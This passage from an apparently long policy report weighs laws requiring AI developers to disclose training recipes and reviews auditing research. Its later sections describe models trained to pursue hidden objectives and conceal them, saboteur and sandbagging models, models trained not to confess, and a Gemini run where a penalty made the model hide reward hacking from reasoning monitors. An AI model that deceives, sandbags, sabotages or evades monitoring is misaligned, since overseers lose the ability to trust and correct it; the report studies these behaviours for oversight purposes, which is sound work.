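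Frontier developers compete largely on algorithms, so each has a strong incentive to find better ones before its rivals. According to the project, this incentive would mostly disappear if rivals could see every improvement immediately.

Its example is neuralese, model reasoning that people can't read. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can monitor it. Yet each company has reason to study architectures that would end this, in case a competitor develops one first. Under total research transparency, a company could see that nobody else was making a serious attempt, and it would gain little from making one itself because its rivals would immediately share the benefit. Under confidential audits, however, a company that developed neuralese would keep its advantage, and would have a reason to persuade the auditors that the method was less dangerous than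 it sounded.

A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's announcement on the Alignment Forum, objects that this neglects first-mover advantage. A company that launches a product first can win customers while others are still copying it. Developers also compete on computing power, which they would not share by publishing their algorithms. *Planned Obsolescence* counts computing power as another big part of the US lead over China. The plan regulates computing power separately, but without such limits, openness might just shift more of the competition from algorithms to chips.

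Also, the incentive would weaken only for developers that have to publish. A developer outside the agreement could read everyone else's work and reveal nothing. This is one reason the US-China deal matters so much to the argument. In the plan, the two governments limit the pace of algorithmic progress directly, and transparency is a backup. If the United States required publication on its own, it would get the extra scrutiny but reduce racing much less.

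### What the plan concedes

The project accepts that algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, and very roughly estimates that two-thirds of it would. It still prefers publication because it considers bad regulation more dangerous than secret projects. It also thinks algorithms are extremely hard to protect from a determined state, so it would rather slow the discovery of new ones.

Planned Obsolescence also concedes that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they couldn't keep the results private. It adds that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan, and calls it "a very tall order" because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the US lead. The METR employee expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and is working on building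 one.

One reader of the announcement also feared that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Another argued that such deep disagreement among experts favours policies that governments can reverse, and that publication is irreversible. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which criticises the wider plan, still supports broad public knowledge of how developers train AI, though it doubts the project's way of providing it.

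The project also describes a less open alternative called filtered transparency. Researchers and auditors would work inside a security boundary, and the auditors would publish reports after both governments had approved any redactions. This is close to confidential disclosure, except that the public would regularly see some of the auditors' findings.

### The House transparency bill

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would require far less and would not need an agreement with China. Representatives Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced it on 26 March 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would have a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later. Developers would publish some information and file more sensitive information with the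 FTC.

The sponsors focus mainly on consumers. In *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), published by Jacobs's office, Beyer says the information would help people decide when to trust a model, for instance where bias could make someone lose out on a loan or a home. According to the statement, artists would also learn more about what goes into training data.

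A company is covered if it offers a foundation model that meets any one of four conditions:

- more than 10 million people use it each month;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
- its training took more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning;
- it performs very well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to, for example, security, public health or civil rights.

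Because of the first condition, the bill would cover popular models that fall below the computing threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases do, according to Kaplan. The FTC could update the numbers by ordinary regulation, whereas Congress would have to approve a new definition under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Neither bill clearly covers models that developers use only internally.

Developers would have to summarise where their training data came from and how they collected it, and say whether they collect data from users. They would also describe the data's size and composition in broad terms, and report the model's known risks, the computing power behind it, and its test results on subjects from biological weapons to hiring. On Shen and colleagues' scale this is mostly level 1a, a description of the data, with a little of level 1b. The bill's official title refers to information about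 "algorithms", but its list doesn't include code, mixture proportions or reward rules. These omissions seem deliberate. "We don't want them giving away their secret sauce", Beyer said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

Developers could redact information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law, if they briefly justified each redaction. Trade secrecy is not a listed ground, but most of the required descriptions are broad enough to provide without revealing a secret.

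The bill exempts "fully open-source" models, which makes sense for a project like Apertus that already publishes much more than the bill requires. But the bill doesn't define the term, so developers who release only a model's weights might claim the exemption too. If they succeeded, the download condition would cover very few models, since it applies only to models whose weights are released.

The FTC would treat a violation of the bill as an unfair or deceptive practice. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill relies on the agency's existing powers and creates no new penalties. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, told Bloomberg Government that transparency would encourage companies to "race to the top" on safety. This hope differs from the AI Futures Project's because companies would still compete on secret algorithms as well as on published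 safeguards.

Without a legal duty to disclose, AI companies have recently become less open with the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies each year, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Some of the fall may reflect new questions and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

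The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) showed no further action as of late August. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. In September, four senators from both parties proposed the AI Systems Transparency Act, which would have the FTC enforce public disclosure about user data, safeguards and risks, as Walter reported in *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (2026).

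Jacobs and Beyer have since turned to a broader bill with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces the outline of their SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from developers, and would let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency. The three have not yet published the full text.

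### One training change under three systems

If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Its reasoning would then be much less useful to anyone monitoring the model. Many companies have said they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on written reasoning, but several have reported training on it by accident, according to Planned Obsolescence.

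| System | Who could learn of the change | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone who searches the code or logs, including rivals | From March | Compare the model before and after, publish the results, and press for a ban |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department staff, if they request the scoring rules | Whenever the department asks, probably shortly before June | Warn the developer and Congress, but not block a compliant developer's release |
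| House transparency bill | Possibly nobody outside the company | At release, if the developer mentions it | Ask questions, or complain to the FTC if the published account is false |

Total research transparency would give outsiders up to three months to find the problem before release, and they could run their own experiments to see how serious it was. The Energy Department could also test the model, since it can demand the weights, but its staff would have to realise that the scoring rules mattered. They could not freely consult outside researchers who had studied the problem, and another developer making the same mistake might never hear about it.

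The House bill would require the developer to publish an overview of past edits to the model and describe its efforts to align the model with a recognised standard or published specification. The developer could probably do both without mentioning the penalty. If it had publicly promised not to train on written reasoning, the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive, but someone would first have to tell the agency that the developer had broken it.

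In this case, other developers and researchers would mainly need to know that the developer had penalised certain statements in the model's reasoning, and in which training runs. Publishing that would reveal very little of the recipe. A confidential overseer with the power to publish such findings could therefore provide much of the benefit of openness, but only for problems its own staff recognised.

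## The case against requiring recipes

Most opponents of recipe disclosure would still have developers tell the public what their models can do, how they tested them and how they manage the risks. They think that making developers also hand over their training data and methods would reveal little more about the dangers, while giving officials valuable secrets and some control over when models are released.

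### Reporting what a model can do

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They did agree on four transparency measures, which they discussed on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Their written version is the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), from the centre-right think tank where Ball is a fellow:

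- Developers would tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, as their own safety plans define it. They could report through a government institute that keeps the company's name secret.
- They would publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do.
- They would publish their safety cases, with redactions. No regulator would have to approve them.
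- The law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

The first measure deliberately leaves out "proprietary details about how a capability was attained". If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the government needs to know that, whether the ability came from biology papers or from reinforcement learning. Developers can also reach the same ability in different ways. A recipe is an unreliable guide to how a model will behave, and testing the model is more direct.

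Supporters of recipe disclosure reply that a capability report leaves out whatever nobody tested for. The developer decides in its own plan which capabilities count as major, so a report can be accurate and still omit a dangerous one. Published principles have a similar gap, because they describe what the company wants and not what it rewarded. A developer might publish a principle that its model should admit failure, while a faulty practice task rewarded the model for hiding failure. Whistleblower protection would help only if an employee had noticed the fault.

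Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, similarly argues that laws requiring dataset disclosure leave hidden the practices, standards and reasons that shape an AI system. Code and logs would reveal many of the practices but fewer of the reasons, so an overseer would probably have to question staff too.

This reply shows that capability reports are incomplete, but not that an overseer with the recipe would find what they omit. For known dangers such as help with biological weapons, Ball and Kokotajlo's approach seems sufficient if the tests are good. The case for requiring the recipe depends on flaws that testers don't know to look for.

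Ball and Kokotajlo have since diverged. Ball is joining OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). Kokotajlo now argues for the far more open *AI 2040* plan, including in an interview with Lawfare.

### Competition and the cost of compliance

Google makes the competition argument most directly. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company urged the US government to oppose mandated disclosures that reveal trade secrets, let competitors duplicate products, or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. A recipe would save a rival a great deal of work. Anyone who copies the Marin team's data mixture, for instance, can skip training the thousand small models the team used to find it.

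Most of this is an objection to public disclosure, since rivals learn nothing from a confidential deposit unless it leaks. But Google makes no exception for a confidential recipient, and its worry about adversaries applies to any government computer that spies might break into. Confidentiality therefore answers the objection only to the extent that the overseer can keep the material secure. Google does accept that developers should document how they trained a model for business customers who need this to comply with the law.

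Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation told Bloomberg Government that the House transparency bill seemed designed to create new ways to sue AI companies, several of which already face copyright claims. Confidential disclosure to an overseer would largely avoid this problem, provided that litigants could not obtain the overseer's files.

In *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault is more concerned about startups. Disclosure laws punish inaccurate or incomplete statements, so companies have to spend heavily on checking what they disclose. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may have none. If each state also has its own rules, Perault expects small companies to fall further behind and the market to become more concentrated. He gives no figure for the cost.

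His alternative is a short public fact sheet for each new base model. It could list the release date, training data cutoff, supported languages, company headquarters, a link to the terms of service, and scores on standard benchmarks. Startups that fine-tune someone else's model would not have to publish one. The sheet would be cheap to produce and might help customers choose a model, but an overseer would learn almost nothing from it about the model's dangers.

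Size thresholds address most of the worry about startups. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that meet its threshold of 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that size can afford a compliance team. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, has no revenue or spending test, but few small companies could pay for a training run above its threshold of 10^26 operations.

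The cost also depends on whether a law asks for records that already exist. AB 412, a California bill, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (Techdirt, 2026) that this information often doesn't exist. A developer does have its code, settings and scoring rules, because it could not have trained the model without them. Handing these over might be cheaper than writing a public description and having lawyers check every sentence. The larger expenses would be transferring the material securely, keeping an unchanged copy of the data, reviewing contracts with data vendors, and paying staff to answer the overseer's questions.

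It is hard to estimate those expenses from existing laws. Anthropic says California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks, formalises practices that responsible laboratories already follow. That suggests complying with SB 53 adds little to Anthropic's expenses, but developers don't already give their recipes to anyone.

### A veto on release

Ball called S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. Reason, a libertarian magazine, wrongly describes the bill as requiring the Energy Department's approval before release. The department could not block a developer that complied, but it would have no deadline for its requests, so an official who wanted to delay a model could keep asking for more.

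Events in June 2026 made this fear more plausible. The Trump administration had just set up a testing programme that it called voluntary. It then temporarily withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that this amounted to licensing. Because the government had no standard for what was safe enough, Ball expected it to refuse every request for a general release.

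Ball takes the catastrophic risks seriously, but he thinks such delays do harm. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every lost week is expensive. They also need large-scale use to learn how to improve their safeguards. And if only the government and a few big companies can use the best models, already powerful institutions gain more power. Ball wrote this shortly before starting at OpenAI, which benefits from early release, though he says the views are his own.

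Lawmakers could meet much of this objection by separating the duty to disclose from the ban on deployment. A developer would have to deposit its recipe by a fixed date or pay a fine, but it could release the model in the meantime. A short waiting period before release would be a compromise. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for government testing, under which the developer may release the model without penalty if the agency misses a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff.

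Supporters would lose something by this, because nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. MIRI's author also lists a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary" among the bill's benefits, so Ball is right that some supporters would welcome a brake on development. A fixed waiting period would keep most of the early warning without allowing an open-ended delay.

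The risk of political interference is a much stronger objection to the bill's ban on deployment than to recipe disclosure. The administration restricted models in June although no law entitled it to their recipes, so leaving recipes out of a statute would not prevent such interference. But a hostile agency could use a full recipe to find grounds for complaint. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that companies might be wary of rules written by the FTC, given criticism that it has become politicised.

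### More than an agency could use

S. 2938 would let the Energy Department request all of a developer's training data. At one second per document, a person would need almost 600 years to get through the 18.7 billion documents that Marin started with, not counting the code and logs.

Ball comes closest to making this objection, although he stresses the shortage of experts rather than the volume of files. He wrote in June that nobody he knew in the administration had worked at the frontier of AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, had hired a leader with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days. Ball adds that government pay puts off the best candidates and that agencies are slow to buy computing power.

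No overseer would try to read everything, though. Its staff could read the scoring rules and the data-selection code, and search the rest with software, including AI models. Ball himself expects AI to help with continuous audits of developers. He would give the work to government-licensed private organisations because they could pay more and hire faster. Such organisations could examine recipes as well as safety plans, so a lack of experts in government is only a reason to choose a different overseer.

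An overseer's lack of skilled staff is also a good reason to start small. Until it has them, depositing recipes with it mostly gives thieves another target, and the public may assume that someone has checked a model when nobody has. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new duties only as it gains staff, money and equipment. A disclosure law could likewise begin with scoring rules and other short documents, then require more as the overseer gains those resources.

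### What developers would report instead

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would put much of the alternative into law. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan.

Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report by the model's release. The report would cover the model's intended use, any assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and outsiders' role in those assessments. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to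 hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | What developers would report | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures | New capabilities, intended behaviour, safety cases | When a major capability first appears; no fixed dates for the rest | The public |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Safety framework, test findings and the response to them, incidents | Government testing before release; an audit every year | The public, with redactions; CAISI and outside assessors |
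| Anthropic's framework | Safety framework, test results, overall risk, incidents | With each notably riskier release; risk reports every six months | The public, with redactions; an evaluator who sees the full reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents, risks from internal use | At release; within 72 hours of discovering an incident; every three months for internal use | The public, with redactions; the Commerce Department; auditors and verifiers |
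| S. 2938 | Code, training data, weights, details of training | Whenever the Energy Department asks, with no release until the developer complies | The Energy Department |

The FRONTIER Act could allow access to recipes. A verifier could see any unredacted records and systems it reasonably needs to assess catastrophic risk, which might well include scoring rules or training data. It would report to the department at least every six months and describe any serious limits on its access. The department would receive unredacted copies of the published reports but would not have the power to demand the whole recipe. Because the developer would choose and hire the verifier, much would depend on how firmly the verifier insisted on access.

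Like S. 2938, the bill would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, because it would require release reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per day of violation, which is the minimum under S. 2938.

The alternative has better political prospects. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that by June 2026 the strictest state bills had made little progress, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. The modest bills pass more easily partly because they require companies to change less.

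### Models used inside a company

Reports that developers publish only at release can miss models that do important work inside the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose regular disclosures about any model that a developer uses for AI research, for producing training data, for testing other models, or for similarly sensitive work. The proposal applies even if the company also sells the model. Developers would disclose four kinds of information:

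- **Capabilities:** how the model compares with public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research skill, and how much of the company's internal computing it uses.
- **Usage:** what tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, how it has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and how the model scores on tests for misalignment.
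- **Governance:** who may use the model, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Developers would report whenever their use of these models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. Because companies may resist the full list, Charnock and colleagues prioritize four items: the behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond, the gap between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review.

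Disclosing information about computing use or model families could alert rivals to a new training run long before release. If rivals saw a company shift computing power towards internal research, they could feel pressure to do the same. Details of monitoring could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade it. A company might also avoid examining its own practices closely so that it has no bad news to report, or excuse weak practices by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones.

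Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing only summaries, delaying some details and sending the rest through secure channels. They concede that a regulator may still dislike what it reads, even if the disclosure is confidential. The risks from competitors and attackers would be greater with a full recipe, which contains far more detail.

The question about expert review shows how much an overseer could learn without a recipe. A report that experts reviewed only 5% of the changes to a developer's training process would be alarming, but would reveal no technical secrets. However, the overseer could not tell whether any of the unreviewed changes had done harm, or whether the 5% figure was true. Charnock and colleagues admit that such reports are hard to verify, but believe developers have little incentive to mislead because the reports create a written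 record. That seems optimistic, since a false record does a developer little harm if nobody can check it.

They don't estimate the cost either, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse the quarterly risk summaries that California and New York require. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

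### Where the developers differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept some disclosure, but none has proposed giving an overseer the full recipe. The companies disagree more about what should happen after an outsider finds a problem.

Anthropic has come to support stricter rules. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company asked for "lightweight and flexible" rules under which the largest developers would publish a safety framework and test results. By June 2026 it wanted compulsory outside evaluation and some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. The evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and could ask relevant questions, but could not reveal details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic also suggests limits on the power of the agency that could block releases, such as making it go to court first.

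OpenAI's June blueprint would make government testing compulsory for the most capable models but let developers decide whether to release them. In September, the company's chief global affairs officer went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and said the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to back some state bills it had not endorsed before.

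In its 2025 filing, Google preferred voluntary testing and the model cards that developers already publish. By June 2026 it had also expressed support for the general idea of independent verification, according to Ball. The companies still disagree about the details, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to require outside evaluations every four months.

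Meta belongs to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that asked the Trump administration to guard against "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are members too, and their own proposals now differ so much that the joint filing is weak evidence of what Meta thinks about recipes. xAI has taken the hardest line, suing to block California's law on public summaries of training data, which requires far less than a recipe. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

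## Does seeing the training reveal dangers that testing the model misses?

Opponents of recipe disclosure think testing a model is the best way to learn what it will do, while supporters think some flaws are much easier to find by examining how the model was trained. Researchers can compare the two approaches by training a flaw into a model, then asking auditors with different levels of access to find it. The best-known such experiment, from 2025, favours the supporters' view, though less decisively than it first appears.

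### The auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to identify a model's hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A model that learns to exploit a reward model's biases can score well without giving better answers.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers planted the objective, which was later reproduced in a model that anyone can download. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give high scores to answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or give numbers with needless decimal places. The researchers then trained the model to exploit the biases and to hide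 this. One of the invented biases gave the model a reason to hide it, because reward models supposedly gave very low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

The model learned a general objective, not just a list of habits. In the public copy, the researchers left five of the biases out of the later training, and the model exploited those too, although its earlier training had only described them.

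Three of the four teams found the objective, according to a summary by United Nations University. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth had only black-box access and failed, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Between them, the successful teams studied the model's internal activity, tried to provoke it into revealing the objective, and analysed its training data. The data was valuable because it included the documents about the biases. Someone who searched it for text about AI training could find the explanation written out, while a tester had to notice oddities such as a film recommendation or an unusual decimal, then guess that they had the same cause.

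This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed, because the successful teams also had the weights. Only one team had neither, and another black-box team might have done better. When Marks and colleagues gave the model a third-person description of an assistant's odd behaviour to continue, 11.4% of its continuations revealed something about the biases. Having the model write the user's next message worked 1.2% of the time. A persistent tester could have built on either method, although both failed almost completely on the public copy after Sheshadri and colleagues trained it to conceal the objective.

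The game was also unusually easy for anyone reading the data, because the researchers had planted the flaw by describing it in plain English. If a frontier model learned to exploit its reward model by accident, its data would probably contain no such description. An overseer would have to infer the problem from thousands of slightly odd answers with high scores, or from the scoring code, and nobody has run a version of the game that tests this.

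### Audits without the training data

Three later studies show how well auditors can find a model's flaw without seeing its training data. The results depend heavily on whether the model hides the flaw and how it learned to do so.

Testing works well on a model that hides nothing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two benign versions, and an automated tester produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of the five. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge which were the saboteurs. He classified all five correctly and estimated a chance above 97% that each saboteur was trying to harm the company.

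The automated tester's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three. The tester had also recorded damning examples from the other two, but they went unnoticed among thousands of conversations until the human auditor read the ones with the worst scores. An overseer given trillions of words of training data could likewise have the evidence and miss it.

Models that hide something are much harder to assess. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could. One team prepared five models, some of which did this. Another team had to identify the underperforming ones without knowing how the models had been trained. It classified only one of the five correctly when it could examine the models' internal activity as well as their answers, and two when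 it could also train the models further.

A record of the training would presumably have quickly shown which models the first team had trained to answer worse than they could. But the experiment imitates a developer that tries to fool its evaluators, and such a developer might also falsify its records. The result is therefore better evidence that evaluators can miss the problem even with access to a model's internals than that disclosure would reveal it.

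The largest of the three studies is *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, inventing citations and secret loyalty to a country. To plant the behaviours, the researchers trained some models on documents describing the behaviour, as in the auditing game, and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

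An AI agent acted as the auditor. It questioned each model with one of 13 sets of tools, made up to ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised the rate to 58%, was a black-box one in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools for examining the model's internals generally did worse than that, and one of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the rate to 22.3%.

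Opponents of recipe disclosure can fairly cite this result as evidence that clever questioning can work better than looking inside a model. But no set of tools included the training data, so the study can't show whether the data would have worked better than both.

These results do show that a tester needs to know something about the recipe to interpret a test. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, even against the stronger training not to confess. It helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations, and lost most of its advantage when they had the stronger training. Finding nothing is therefore reassuring if a model learned from documents, but nearly worthless if it learned from demonstrations. An overseer could tell which kind of model it had from a short description of the post-training, without seeing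 the data.

Training a model not to confess also leaves records that are easy to notice. Sheshadri and colleagues made their models secretive by collecting conversations in which the model had confessed, rewriting them to remove the confession, and training on the new versions. An overseer who found thousands of these original and rewritten conversations in a developer's post-training data would have good reason to ask what they were for, even without knowing what the model was hiding.

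### A penalty on written reasoning

In these experiments, researchers put the flaws in the models on purpose. A case that Google published in October 2026 is closer to what supporters of disclosure worry about, because it began with a mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, which is getting a high score without properly doing the task, had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning too.

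Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was behaving better. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

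Together these figures imply a larger change than either does alone. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

Google also looked at a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the silence, though the evidence still comes from one small run that was not part of any model Google sells.

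An overseer who knew that the penalty reached the reasoning would have distrusted the reasoning, but would probably have needed the code to find out. A written description of the recipe would have mentioned a penalty for shortcuts, which sounds like a safety measure. Google's staff would have written that in good faith, because they didn't intend the penalty to reach the reasoning. Even with the code, an outsider might have missed the mistake, as the people who wrote it did.

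Testing could also have revealed part of the problem. Google measured the rise in unmentioned shortcuts by examining the model's solutions as well as its reasoning, and an outside tester with enough programming tasks could do the same. But the tester would have had to think of comparing the solutions with the reasoning, and would have found the unmentioned shortcuts without learning their cause. On tasks where shortcuts are harder to recognise than in code, the tester might have seen nothing wrong.

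Knowing the cause also helps other researchers find out how widespread a problem is. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* follows up an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks then misbehaved in unrelated ways. The outside researchers could not tell whether this would happen to other models, because they did not know the details of Anthropic's post-training or its practice tasks. They called this an obstacle to further work and began reproducing the experiment themselves. An overseer with several developers' recipes could check whether other developers trained their models in a similar way, but it would need permission to share what it found.

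There is also a case for keeping recipes after a model's release. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better than any current model at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not exist. Researchers can run a new test on an old model if the developer still offers it, but they need a record of the training to learn why the model behaves as it does.

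### How much access an auditor needs

Access has costs for developers, so it matters whether a little of it would do nearly as much good as a lot. Goyal and colleagues studied this in November 2026 by varying three resources at once:

- **Access** is how much of the model's working the auditor can see. At the lowest level the auditor sees only the answer. At the next it also sees how confident the model is, and after that it sees the activity in the model's internal layers, beginning with those nearest the output.
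- **Data** is the number of questions the auditor can ask the model. It has nothing to do with the data the model was trained on.
- **Compute** is the size of the auditor's own program, a small neural network known as a probe, which learns to do the audit from examples.

They trained probes 64 times with each combination of the three resources and looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where such combinations exist, an auditor who is short of one resource can make up for it with more of another.

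In the first audit task, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people on average. The researchers built 1,650 classifiers, some fairer than others, and let the probe see between 4 and 100 answers. If the probe was reasonably large, seeing more answers reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This kind of unfairness is a property of the answers, so asking more questions is the natural way to measure it.

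The second task was to catch a developer who cheated by secretly returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The researchers scored how well the probe separated manipulated responses from honest ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect. A probe given only the answers scored about 0.5 however many questions the auditor asked, because the developer had chosen false answers that looked plausible. Access to the model's confidence added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

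The third task used four real language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. The probe had to classify each reply as a lie or not. The scores below are averages across the models, on the same scale as before.

| What the probe learned from | Without internal access | With one internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Seeing one internal layer thus helped slightly more than having thirty times as many conversations. Each extra layer added 0.01 or less. This is the study's clearest case of diminishing returns, although results for Mistral, one of the four models, kept improving as the probe saw more layers.

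The probe had been trained on lies of the same type as all of these. On new types, the average score of a probe with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one type, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probe did no better than guessing on two of the models. More access sometimes made the probe worse, perhaps because it had learned details peculiar to the lies it was trained on. So an auditor can be nearly perfect at catching known forms of deception and still be poor at catching a new one, which is what worries supporters of disclosure.

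The study provides little evidence for either side on the question of recipes. Goyal and colleagues varied how much of the model the auditor could see, but never gave it the training data, which they leave to future work. Diminishing returns from seeing more internal layers are fairly unsurprising, since the layers are successive stages of the same calculation and overlap a great deal. A scoring rule is a different sort of information, and the study gives no indication whether it would add a lot or very little to what an auditor already knows from the model's internals.

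Its more useful lesson is that the right access depends on the danger. A law concerned with discrimination could require developers to answer many more test questions without disclosing their recipes. The value of other help short of a recipe also depends on the danger. In an experiment published by Anthropic, an automated auditor received real system prompts, tool descriptions and code from a model's working environment to help it build more convincing tests. Its tests for reward hacking then passed as more realistic than real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the amount of hacking they found did not change significantly.

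### Data that looks harmless

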